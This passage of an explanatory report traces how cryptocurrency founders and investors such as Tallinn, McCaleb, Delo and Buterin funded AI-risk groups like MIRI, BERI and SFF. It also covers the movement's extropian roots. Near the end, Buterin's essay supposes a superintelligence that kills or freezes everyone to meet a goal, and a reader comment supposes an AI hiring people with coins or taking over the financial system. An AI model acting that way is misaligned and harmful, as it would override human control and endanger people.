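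On 22 March 2018 Ding told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their money from Alameda, which had by then lost track of millions of dollars and recorded some losses as profits. Tallinn confirmed in an email to Semafor that he had recalled his loans, but said he had never heard of any mismanagement and that Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. Both accounts could be true if only Ding was worried about how the firm was run.

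Tallinn supplied 95% of the $116 million. Alameda's founders belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and had started the firm to raise money for the movement. Cryptocurrency investors outside the movement had not taken them seriously. Without Tallinn, they would have had to start much smaller.

Bankman-Fried later founded the exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Before the collapse, FTX's wealth funded a grantmaker called the Future Fund. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists BERI's funding up to July 2022, including more than $7 million from Tallinn, $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million from SFF and $100,000 from the Future Fund. Three of these four sources had ties to Tallinn, since SFF distributed mostly his money and Bankman-Fried had started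 out with a loan from him.

### BERI's grants, 2017–2018

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, founded BERI in 2017 to give university research groups free services and support. BERI soon began making grants as well. In December 2017 Tallinn gave about $5 million to its grants programme, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

BERI's revenue that year was $8.28 million, according to Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn's December gift made up about 60% of it. Open Philanthropy had given $403,890 in July, which its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes as support for BERI's staff and its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Smaller known gifts came to about $250,000. The remaining $2.6 million or so has no named donor. Tallinn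 may have given part of it, since BERI announced its first grants in September, before his December gift.

The largest recipient of BERI's early grants was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that Critch had co-founded to teach people to reason better. It received $100,000 in December 2017 and $800,000 in January 2018 to help buy a permanent venue. In February or March it received another $100,000 to develop a new version of LessWrong. The Future of Life Institute received $150,000 in two grants, MIRI received $200,000 in two grants, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received $25,000 for two scholarly meetings. CFAR received 73% of the $1.375 million in these grants.

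BERI received Tallinn's money much faster than it could spend it. It spent $669,000 in 2017 and ended the year with net assets of $7.6 million. Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists 18 grants totalling $5.92 million from 2018 onward.

In early 2018 BERI set up a separate charity, the BERI Support Fund, to add oversight to its grantmaking. The fund's first tax return, reproduced by Siviq, lists a single noncash gift of $1,532,801, described only as "in-kind property". The fund sold the property for $1,513,378, a loss of 1.3%. The donor's name is withheld from the public copy.

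The gift could well have been Tallinn's Ether, but this is a guess, because the return doesn't identify the donor or the property. The return does list fundraising in Europe, where Tallinn lives, and he was already paying for BERI's grants.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

In 2019 BERI decided to stop handling Tallinn's grants to charities, according to *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. Critch oversaw the transfer and set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with Tallinn's support. BERI provided about $2 million of Tallinn's money to start it, according to SFF. SFF keeps its own money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity, and recommends grants from that account. It also recommends grants for Tallinn and other donors to make themselves.

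The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants by the "S-Process", or "Simulation Process". Each of several recommenders estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organization, depending on how much it has already received. The funders then use a spreadsheet to simulate what would happen if they delegated different amounts of money to different recommenders. Six people served as recommenders in the last quarter of 2019, according to the fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019).

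Critch was one of the recommenders, and the round awarded $150,000 to CFAR, which he had co-founded. He had also founded BERI and worked at MIRI, so he had ties to the donor, both intermediaries and some of the main recipients. The other recommenders also had a say under the S-Process, but Tallinn still depended on advice from a small community whose members often knew the applicants.

Jed McCaleb, whose XRP donation was MIRI's largest gift in 2013, joined as a funder in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists him, Tallinn and SFF as the funders for the second half of that year. The totals below are sums of SFF's published grants.

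| Round | SFF's own account | Tallinn | McCaleb | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | $880,000 | none listed | none listed | $880,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | $920,000 | none listed | none listed | $920,000 |
| First half of 2020 | $650,000 | $920,000 | $250,000 | $1,820,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | $432,000 | $2,705,000 | $250,000 | $3,605,000 |

The last total includes $218,000 from a source that SFF lists only as "SAF". The fourth-quarter total for 2019 is slightly below the range of $1 million to $2 million that a recommender had announced in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*.

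SFF spent most of the $2 million from BERI in its two 2019 rounds. Its account paid out $2.88 million over all four rounds, so it must have received roughly $900,000 more from an unidentified source. Tallinn and SFF's account together supplied 90% of the $7.2 million awarded in the two years, and McCaleb supplied 7%.

The next table shows where the largest amounts went. It counts LessWrong as part of CFAR, which received the money on its behalf.

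| Recipient | From BERI, September 2017 to March 2018 | From SFF's four rounds, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR, including LessWrong | $1,000,000 | $1,204,000 |
| CHAI | none listed | $779,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | $640,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, a career advice group | none listed | $500,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | none listed | $439,000 |
| MIRI | $200,000 | $883,000 |

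Some of the money went to causes other than AI and existential risk. SFF recommended $160,000 for the Longevity Research Institute and $100,000 for a meditation project. Tallinn has said that extending human life is very important, though less so than preventing the end of civilization.

### Which transfers were in cryptocurrency

The records support counting only some of Tallinn's transfers as cryptocurrency money, and none of those went to an AI risk nonprofit. His statement that he held mostly cryptocurrency does not establish that the rest of his giving came from it.

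| Transfer | Amount | Tallinn's money? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to BERI, December 2017 | about $5 million | yes | not stated |
| Gift to Faculty, January 2018 | about $434,000 | yes | Ether |
| Loan to Alameda | $110 million | yes | Ether |
| Gift to BERI Support Fund, 2018 | $1.53 million | donor withheld | "in-kind property" |
| BERI's grant to SFF, 2019 | about $2 million | yes, through BERI | not stated |
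| Gift to Faculty, March 2020 | about $316,000 | yes | Bitcoin |
| His grants through SFF, 2020 | $3.63 million | yes | not stated |

Much of Tallinn's giving probably came from cryptocurrency. He had a good reason to donate it whenever a recipient could accept it, and he gave BERI $5 million in the month when Bitcoin peaked. But he also owned shares in startups, and the AI risk organizations he ultimately funded could have received dollars without knowing what he had sold to raise them.

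### The pledge tied to Ether

Tallinn's own description of the pledge shows how closely he linked his giving to Ether. From 2020 to 2024 he committed to giving at least 20,000 times the lowest price of one Ether that year, as he explained when he reported his results in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. In symbols, with P for the price of Ether in dollars,

minimum giving in a year = 20,000 × (lowest P during that year)

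Tallinn counts only what he calls "endpoint grants", apparently meaning money that reaches the organizations that will use it. A transfer to an intermediary such as SFF would not count until SFF passed it on.

The prices and donations below come from Tallinn's yearly reports. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* omits the lowest price for 2020 but reports that he gave $4.3 million, about twice his minimum. If he used the same formula that year, his minimum was about $2.15 million and the lowest price was about $107.

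| Year | Lowest price of Ether | Minimum pledged | Amount given | Given as a multiple of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $107 | about $2.15 million | $4.3 million | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0 million | $51 million | 1.2 |

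Over the five years, Tallinn promised about $102 million and gave about $144 million. The figures for individual years are less exact than the total because he sometimes reports a grant late. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, he mentioned a substantial project that he had left out and might add in a later year. He also noted that $1.9 million of that year's total went to organizations that make grants themselves, though he would have been well above his minimum without it.

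Under this formula, Tallinn would never need more than 20,000 Ether to meet the pledge, because the price is never below the year's lowest price. Paying the full minimum pledged for 2021 in May, when Ether was at about $4,170, would have taken only about 3,400 coins.

The pledged minimum rises only if the price stays higher for a full calendar year, but a single day of low prices can reduce it immediately. Nobody can therefore know the final amount until the year is over. If the pledge had applied in 2018, it would have been worth nearly $25 million at January's price of $1,240 and no more than about $2.6 million by December.

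Because of the delay, Tallinn's minimum rose by 38% in 2022 even though Ether crashed that year. Ether was near $740 at the end of 2020 and then rose steeply, so its lowest price in 2021 almost certainly came in the first days of January, and the 2021 boom did little to raise that year's minimum. In the 2022 crash, Ether fell to less than a quarter of its May 2021 price but stayed above its 2021 low.

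Tallinn's giving was steadier than the price. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* records a slight rise that year, from $22 million to $23 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* shows that his giving then almost doubled to $44 million, a larger increase than his pledge required. A donor whose fortune is many times his yearly giving can keep giving through a bad year if he is willing, and the pledge's formula mattered less to recipients than Tallinn's willingness to exceed it.

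The rise in Ether's price was harder for Tallinn to manage than the crash. His grants through SFF grew from $3.6 million in 2020 to $18.4 million in 2021, according to SFF's list. He wrote in his report for 2021 that SFF's process alone could not handle the amounts he would have to give if the price held.

Even so, individual organizations could not rely on a share of the growth. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received $349,000 through SFF in 2020 and $48,000 in 2021. The Future of Life Institute received $510,000 in 2020 and nothing the next year. Because Tallinn had guaranteed a total, AI risk organizations could reasonably expect that money would be available, but each still had to persuade the recommenders in every round and so could not budget for a grant.

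### Tallinn's giving in 2025 and 2026

The pledge ended with 2024, but Tallinn kept giving. He made more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first three months of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round. He said that "SFF funds are getting ridiculously contested" when he explained a new experiment with matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

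Rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have grown substantially since 2019. The 2024 round distributed $19.86 million, all from Tallinn, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and the 2025 round came to $34.33 million, according to Longterm Wiki. SFF handled about two fifths of the $51 million Tallinn gave in 2024, down from more than four fifths of his giving in 2020 and 2021.

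SFF expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round for 2026, but the final figure was $63.64 million. Much of the difference came from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, who joined as a second funder. SFF's list shows two amounts for each grant that Tallinn and Moskovitz both funded. If the amounts follow the order of the donors' names, Tallinn's part of the round was about $25 million, plus up to $9 million in matching pledges, and Moskovitz's was about $29 million.

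Tallinn's largest grant in that round was $2.73 million to Oath Technologies, slightly more than he gave through SFF in the entire second half of 2020. Outside the grant rounds, he committed at least $5 million to a prize for arranging security inspections between leading AI companies.

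## Ben Delo's co-funding with Open Philanthropy, 2019–2020

In November 2019 Ben Delo, a British co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, agreed to give Open Philanthropy about $5 million a year for grants meant to protect humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy then told several organizations that part of their grants would come from him, including $1.46 million of MIRI's grant. After US prosecutors charged Delo in October 2020, Open Philanthropy ended the partnership and never received any of his money. The organizations still got their grants in full because Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid his share.

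### The plan

Delo founded BitMEX with Arthur Hayes and Samuel Reed in about 2014 and later served as its chief operating officer. BitMEX sells derivatives, contracts that let customers bet on a cryptocurrency's price without owning it. An exchange earns fees whether prices rise or fall, so Delo's wealth depended less directly on the price of any one coin than McCaleb's or Buterin's.

In 2019 Delo signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their fortunes. In his pledge letter, he wrote that future generations' lives are as valuable as our own and that the present may be a critical time for protecting them. His first contact with the effective altruism movement was Effective Giving UK, a nonprofit that advises wealthy donors and has since become Longview Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, wrote in *Co-funding Partnership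 with Ben Delo* (2019) that the nonprofit helped Delo settle on the long-term future as his top priority and then initiated Delo's partnership with Open Philanthropy.

Under the plan, Open Philanthropy would investigate organizations and choose the grants, and Delo would pay for part of them. His money could go to AI risk, biosecurity, other global catastrophic risks or the effective altruism movement, so he had not promised AI risk organizations any particular amount.

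Open Philanthropy did not need the money to keep operating. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2020, so Delo's $5 million would have covered less than 2.5% of them. He described such partnerships as rare and not a major priority, but he hoped Open Philanthropy would eventually work with many donors.

### The 2020 grant to MIRI

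In February 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) announced the grant that April and said that about $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million from the partnership with Delo.

Open Philanthropy's page for the grant lists only the total, but the records of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, confirm the split. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the grant as $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less than the total. The lower figure reflects the original plan, since Moskovitz and Tuna ultimately paid the full amount.

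In 2020, MIRI was also due to receive about $1.06 million from an earlier Open Philanthropy grant. Together, the two grants would provide $4.38 million in each of 2020 and 2021, or roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budgets, which implies budgets of about $7.3 million a year. Delo's share averaged $730,000 a year, a tenth of that, and would have been MIRI's largest contribution from a cryptocurrency donor up to then.

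At the same time, MIRI announced smaller grants of $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed, and $300,000 from BERI. MIRI had included an expected $600,000 from BERI when estimating its reserves, so it was left $300,000 short of that estimate, whereas the loss of Delo's $1.46 million cost it nothing.

### Open Philanthropy's growing share of MIRI's budget

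Open Philanthropy had become MIRI's main funder gradually:

- In 2016 it gave $500,000, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research.
- In 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical inductors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget.
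- In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years, including money that Open Philanthropy added to the original award that November.

The table below compares these payments with other contributions to MIRI and with its spending. The 2018 payment includes the grant for MIRI's retraining programme. The 2019 payment is estimated as the last installment of the 2017 grant plus all of the 2019 grant except the $1.06 million due in 2020. Other contributions for 2020 are those MIRI had reported by December.

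| Year | From Open Philanthropy | From everyone else | MIRI's spending | Open Philanthropy's payment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50 million | $1.8 million | $1.76 million | 28% |
| 2017 | $1.25 million | $4.6 million | $2.12 million | 59% |
| 2018 | $1.40 million | $4.1 million | $3.66 million | 38% |
| 2019 | $2.84 million | $1.7 million | $6.05 million | 47% |
| 2020 | $4.38 million | $2.0 million | $7.72 million | 57% |

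Between 2018 and 2020, Open Philanthropy's yearly payments rose by about $3 million, which more than offset a fall of about $2.1 million in contributions from everyone else. Gifts from individuals fell further than the table shows, because the 2020 figure for other contributors includes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to pay for about half of MIRI's budget, which had more than tripled since 2017, so it probably did not set out to make up for lost cryptocurrency gifts. Its funding still had that effect, and MIRI could keep its larger staff after its 2019 deficit. But MIRI came to depend on one grantmaker for more than half of its spending.

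### Other grants that Delo was to help fund

Ought, a nonprofit that studied how machines could help people reason about difficult questions, also expected money from Delo. In February 2020 it announced $3.8 million in donations, including $2,593,333 from Open Philanthropy, and said the partnership with Delo had made $260,000 of this possible (Ought, 2020). Jaan Tallinn gave Ought another $150,000 directly.

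The two funders' records again differ by Delo's share. Open Philanthropy lists its 2020 grant to Ought as $1,593,333, while Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,333,333. The other $1 million that Ought announced presumably came from a grant Open Philanthropy made in November 2019.

There are similar gaps for two effective altruism organizations. Open Philanthropy records a larger grant to 80,000 Hours, the career advice group, than Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* does, and a larger total than Good Ventures for two grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

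| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's figure | Good Ventures' figure | Difference | Difference as a share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7,703,750 | $6,243,750 | $1,460,000 | 18.952% |
| Ought | $1,593,333 | $1,333,333 | $260,000 | 16.318% |
| 80,000 Hours | $3,457,284 | $2,893,125 | $564,159 | 16.318% |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | $4,146,795 | $3,470,121 | $676,674 | 16.318% |

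Delo's involvement in the 80,000 Hours and Centre grants is inferred, but the evidence is strong. The gap is the same percentage of those grants as of Ought's, and Ought named Delo as the source of its $260,000. Open Philanthropy seems to have assigned him a fixed share of these three grants and a somewhat larger share of MIRI's.

On this reading, Delo was to pay $2.96 million toward the four organizations' grants, about three fifths of what he planned to give in a year. $1.72 million of that was for MIRI and Ought, the two that worked on AI.

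Delo also gave to some organizations directly. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts his total at between £400,000 and £1 million, all given before 2020. He also funded the Legal Priorities Project, which studied how law could protect future generations. In their accounts, neither organization specifies whether he gave cryptocurrency or ordinary money.

### Charges, guilty plea and pardon

On 1 October 2020 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Delo, Hayes, Reed and Gregory Dwyer, BitMEX's first employee, for violating the Bank Secrecy Act and conspiring to violate it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founders And Executives Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Exchange Charged*). The act requires financial companies to have a programme for preventing money laundering, including checks on who their customers are. Prosecutors alleged that BitMEX had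 incorporated in the Seychelles to avoid these rules while continuing to serve Americans. The CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, brought a civil case over BitMEX's trading business at the same time.

Delo pleaded guilty to one count of violating the Bank Secrecy Act on 24 February 2022 and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. In *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations*, prosecutors said that BitMEX filed no suspicious activity reports between 2014 and September 2020. They also said that Delo let a US-based customer keep trading because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin", and falsified the record of where that customer lived.

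A judge sentenced Delo to 30 months' probation on 15 June 2022. President Trump pardoned him on 27 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)*. The full term of probation would have ended about three months before the pardon. Trump also pardoned Hayes, Reed, Dwyer and HDR Global Trading, the company behind BitMEX.

Open Philanthropy had ended the partnership long before the pardon. In an update to his 2019 announcement, Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy had told "a few grantees" about Delo's share before learning of the charges, and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all of those grants. MIRI updated its own announcement to say that the size of its grant had not changed.

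### How this differed from a gift of coins

McCaleb and Buterin each decided for themselves to support MIRI and gave it cryptocurrency. Delo would have left that decision to Open Philanthropy, whose staff evaluated organizations professionally. Before Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, four technical advisers and eight outside academics helped review MIRI's recent research. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers judged the work they reviewed to be roughly what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

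Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, slightly less than MIRI's valuation of McCaleb's XRP gift. MIRI's senior staff had to spend considerable time on the review, whereas McCaleb had offered his XRP before MIRI asked.

Open Philanthropy fixed the 2020 grant to MIRI in dollars and spread it over two years, so MIRI could hire without having to track the price of Ether or decide when to sell it. Delo and Open Philanthropy bore any risk from falling cryptocurrency prices.

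Open Philanthropy's other funding mattered most when the partnership failed, because Moskovitz and Tuna covered the $1.46 million for MIRI that Delo did not pay. If Delo had promised MIRI that money directly and then not paid, MIRI would have lost enough to cover about ten weeks of its 2020 spending. An adviser such as Effective Giving UK could have helped Delo choose the same grants, but it could not have replaced his money without another willing donor.

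The arrangement protected recipients' reputations less. Both MIRI and Ought had publicly thanked or named Delo for money he never provided. If Open Philanthropy had already passed his money on to them, they would also have had to decide whether to keep it.

Julia Wise, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the Centre and 80,000 Hours had learned of the charges from the news. In February 2021 she reported that the Centre had hired an outside company to check the background of anyone giving more than $20,000 a year, and had arranged for TRM Labs, which follows coins across public ledgers, to trace every cryptocurrency donation.

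Tracing the coins probably would not have been enough to stop the Centre from accepting Delo's money. Tracing can show that coins came from a theft or a blacklisted account, but the case against Delo concerned how BitMEX treated its customers. A background check might have raised questions about an offshore exchange with American users, though prosecutors had not yet made their case public when Delo agreed to the partnership.

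Other readers debated whether charities should ever refuse such money. Cullen O'Keefe, a board member of the Legal Priorities Project, argued that they should refuse it only in extreme cases. He wrote that refusing a donation leaves the money with someone who may spend it less well, and that charities could limit the harm to their reputations by accepting gifts anonymously.

Max Daniel replied that anonymity would be hard to maintain because the senior staff who deal with large donors often set an organization's strategy. Outsiders could not easily check that a donor had no influence, and a donor could gain influence by threatening to reveal an embarrassing gift. His objection is especially strong for AI risk organizations that need the trust of AI companies, which might not want to work with a group funded by someone they distrust. O'Keefe later wrote that a private conversation had persuaded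 him the Centre was right to tighten its checks.

Wise acknowledged that the law did not strictly require many of the new measures. The Centre wanted to avoid suggesting that how people make their money doesn't matter as long as they give it away. It also expected more donors from cryptocurrency and other new industries where the rules were still unsettled. The collapse of FTX in 2022 exposed charities to the same kind of risk on a much larger scale. In 2023, the UK's Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the Centre's legal parent, by then called Effective Ventures.

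## Why cryptocurrency founders and investors gave to AI risk

Cryptocurrency donors gave different reasons for funding work on AI risk. Ben Delo wrote that he wanted to protect future generations. Jed McCaleb expected human-level AI soon and wanted nonprofits to work on its safety. Vitalik Buterin thought AI safety researchers and Ethereum's designers faced much the same problem. The 2017 boom explains why so many gifts came at once, but most of that year's cryptocurrency donations went to other causes. Contact with the small community around MIRI better explains why some donors chose AI risk.

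### What McCaleb and Buterin wrote

McCaleb (2015) explained his support in a guest post for MIRI's winter fundraiser, two years after his XRP gift. He cited a recent open letter in which leading scientists called for oversight of AI research. He wrote that researchers largely agreed AI was likely to start outperforming people at most cognitive tasks within the century. He expected human-level AI much sooner than people imagined, and thought it could greatly improve people's lives or do great harm. He argued that someone would have to check the decisions and goals of AI systems as they became more capable, and that MIRI was studying how to build reliable systems that could learn human values.

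McCaleb also favored MIRI because it was a nonprofit. Its researchers did not have to earn money for anyone, and he expected this independence to lead to "safer and more neutral results". The argument has some force, since a company can profit from releasing a product before it understands the dangers. But a nonprofit depends on its donors, and McCaleb had supplied a third of MIRI's contributions in 2013.

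Fundraising posts are weak evidence of private motives because people write them to persuade, but in this case evidence from the time of the gift supports the post. In its article on the donation, CoinDesk reported that McCaleb was known for his interest in AI and in the technological Singularity, the idea that smarter-than-human machines will transform the world very quickly. He had also thought of giving MIRI some XRP before anyone there asked him.

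Unlike McCaleb, Buterin connected AI with cryptocurrency, in a 4 July 2016 essay, *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and cryptoeconomics is the design of rules and rewards that keep people honest on a network with nobody in charge. He published it almost eighteen months before his December 2017 gift to MIRI. He thanked Jaan Tallinn for comments on an early version. Tallinn had proposed studying blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, as a way to solve global coordination problems.

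Buterin began by asking whether computer geeks who liked one geeky subject had simply moved on to another. He thought there was a deeper connection, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers in both fields want to control a complex, clever system whose behaviour they can't predict, and they have to do it with a simple system that is hard to change once it exists.
2. In AI safety, the simple part is the goal that designers write down. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer might find that the most reliable method is to kill everyone. If the designers ruled that out, it might freeze everyone instead.
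3. In a cryptocurrency network, the simple part is the software. It has to reward the people who maintain the ledger so that they keep agreeing on a single history, even though they are free to look for loopholes.
4. Both groups have worked on their version of the problem for years and have found partial solutions, so each should study the other's.

Buterin's main example was the recent attack on The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. In June 2016, an attacker drained much of the fund's money by using one of the program's functions in a way its developers had not intended. Because the program also imposed a long delay on every action, Ethereum's users had time to consider changing the network to rescue the money. Buterin concluded that rules which slow a system down are an underrated safeguard. He also saw a similarity between research on AI systems that people can safely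 interrupt and a plan to give a fund's human curators just enough power to stop an attack. A third tool was formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program has some property, such as being unable to take a certain action in less than seven days.

Buterin thought cryptocurrency developers could learn from AI safety researchers too. Some of those researchers had studied how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate where two strangers would cheat each other. Buterin took the idea of a "values handshake" from a short story by Scott Alexander, a popular writer in the LessWrong community. In a values handshake, two such programs agree to pursue the average of their goals. Buterin pointed out that organizations run by public code could actually do this.

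The analogy is weakest on relative intelligence, the point that matters most for AI risk. Buterin described cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150, and AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000. Ethereum's users could respond to the attack on The DAO because they were as clever as the attacker and could change the network itself. People might not get a similar chance to respond to an AI far more capable than they are.

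Readers raised other doubts when Emerson Spartz reposted the essay on LessWrong about five years later. One objected that nothing forces AI designers to rely on a rigid rule. Another replied that humanity itself was the "simple and dumb" system, compared with a superintelligence. A third worried that cryptocurrency could make AI more dangerous, because a program can own coins and hire people without showing a bank identification, but doubted that this mattered much, since a sufficiently advanced AI could also take over the ordinary financial system.

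Buterin's essay shows that he took AI risk seriously before the boom made him much richer, but in it he neither compared AI risk organizations with other charities nor asked anyone to donate to them. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he called existing blockchains "in many ways a joke" and was more interested in new institutions that could help people cooperate, so he wasn't simply promoting his own product.

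### Extropians, cypherpunks and LessWrong

Cryptocurrency and concern about AI risk both have roots in a small online world of the 1990s. The extropians were libertarians who hoped that technology would free people from ageing, death and other human limits. One of their leaders, Max O'Connor (later Max More), took an early interest in electronic cash. According to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, he drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wanted to end the state's control of money, and the cryptographer David Chaum, who wanted to protect payments from surveillance.

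The cypherpunks were programmers who wanted to defend privacy with cryptography. Many were also extropians, as Evans (2022) notes in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 3*. The LessWrong post *A double feature on the Extropians* names all five people in the table below as prominent extropians.

| Person | Extropian list | Cypherpunk list | Known for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal Finney | yes | yes | receiving the first Bitcoin payment |
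| Wei Dai | yes | yes | b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash |
| Nick Szabo | yes | yes | smart contracts and bit gold, another proposal for digital money |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | yes | no known role | co-founding MIRI and starting LessWrong |
| Nick Bostrom | yes | no known role | academic work on existential risk |

Finney, Dai and Szabo were active in both the cypherpunk and extropian discussions. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *About Hal*, Finney urged others on the cypherpunk list to look for alternatives when Chaum's company DigiCash struggled in the mid-1990s, and he launched his own payment system, RPOW, in 2004. Dai posted his b-money proposal to the same list in November 1998. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco wrote in a 2014 CryptoCoinsNews article, *The Extropian Roots of Bitcoin*, that all three also supplied technical detail on cryptography to the extropian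 list. At an extropian conference in 2001, Szabo described self-enforcing contracts, such as one in which a car key works only if the buyer has kept up the payments. Ethereum's developers later built a network for running such contracts.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom belonged to the extropian side of this community, and neither is known to have helped design digital money. They met its designers in general discussions about the future, which covered superintelligent machines and private currencies among many other topics.

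Finney is the clearest link between early Bitcoin and LessWrong. He was the first person to run the Bitcoin software after its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, who sent him ten bitcoins in January 2009 in the first payment between two people, according to *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, a collection of early Bitcoin documents. In August 2009 Finney learned that he had the paralysing disease ALS, and about two months later he published an essay on LessWrong, then in its first year. The essay was about his illness and his hope of still writing software, and did not promote Bitcoin.

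The extropians' connection to Bitcoin is less direct than it may seem from the people involved. Some people suspect that Finney, Dai or Szabo was Nakamoto, but nobody has proved it. Emails Dai published show that Nakamoto had not heard of Szabo's bit gold until Dai mentioned it.

None of the five inventors in the table is among MIRI's largest named cryptocurrency donors. Buterin was born in 1994, so he was a small child when the extropian list was most active. Any influence the list had on him must have come through what its members did later, including Yudkowsky's writing and the LessWrong community.

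Buterin's 2016 essay is good evidence of that influence. In it he used the phrases "edge instantiation", for a system that satisfies its instructions in an extreme and unwanted way, and "complexity of value", for the difficulty of writing down everything people care about. Yudkowsky had introduced both ideas. Buterin had evidently been reading the AI safety community's work well before he gave MIRI any Ether.

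LessWrong probably created few of the fortunes. Advice quoted on the site in 2011 was to buy no more than ten bitcoins. Ten bitcoins sold at the December 2017 peak would have brought about $200,000, little more than half of Christian Calderon's single gift to MIRI that month. The site may have mattered more by convincing people who had bought coins for other reasons that AI risk was worth funding.

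Members of the community also asked for money directly. In May 2021, people from effective altruist and LessWrong investing groups contacted Buterin or approached people close to him, and he made his large donations less than two days after their discussions on Facebook. In the comments on *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, those involved doubted how much difference they had made. Buterin had already written about existential risk and supported MIRI, so their requests may at most have affected the timing or choice of charities.

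Other donors came to AI risk in different ways. Tallinn was supporting MIRI well before the boom, an advisory nonprofit introduced Delo to effective altruism, and the poker players worked with a charity from their own circle. All of these donors had contact with people who took AI risk seriously.

### Early buyers and neglected causes

Buying Bitcoin in 2011 and giving to MIRI that year both meant acting on an argument that most people considered odd. The same person might do both because they trust their own judgment, enjoy unusual ideas or don't mind looking foolish. If one of these traits explains the gifts, early buyers of cryptocurrency should also have supported other causes that most donors overlooked.

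Some cryptocurrency donors to AI risk organizations also funded longevity research. In February 2018, Buterin gave $2.4 million in Ether to the SENS Research Foundation, which looks for ways to repair the damage of ageing. That was three times his gift to MIRI two months earlier. In 2021 he sent new tokens with a nominal value of about $330 million to another anti-ageing charity, the Methuselah Foundation, though their price fell sharply once the news spread. Tallinn funded small grants to longevity research and a meditation project through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

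The Pineapple Fund was the largest example in the 2017 boom. An anonymous donor called "Pine" set it up in December 2017 to give away a Bitcoin fortune. Pine had bought the coins when Bitcoin was still an "obscure phenomenon", according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin Philanthropist and Founder of Pineapple Fund Bids Adieu*. The gifts listed in UK Fundraising's *Pineapple Fund sees anonymous donor give away $86m in bitcoin* (2018) include $5 million for MAPS, which studies psychedelic drugs as medicine, and $5 million for the Open Medicine Foundation, which funds research into chronic fatigue syndrome. These two groups, which together received 18% of the fund's giving, worked on problems that attracted little money from large donors.

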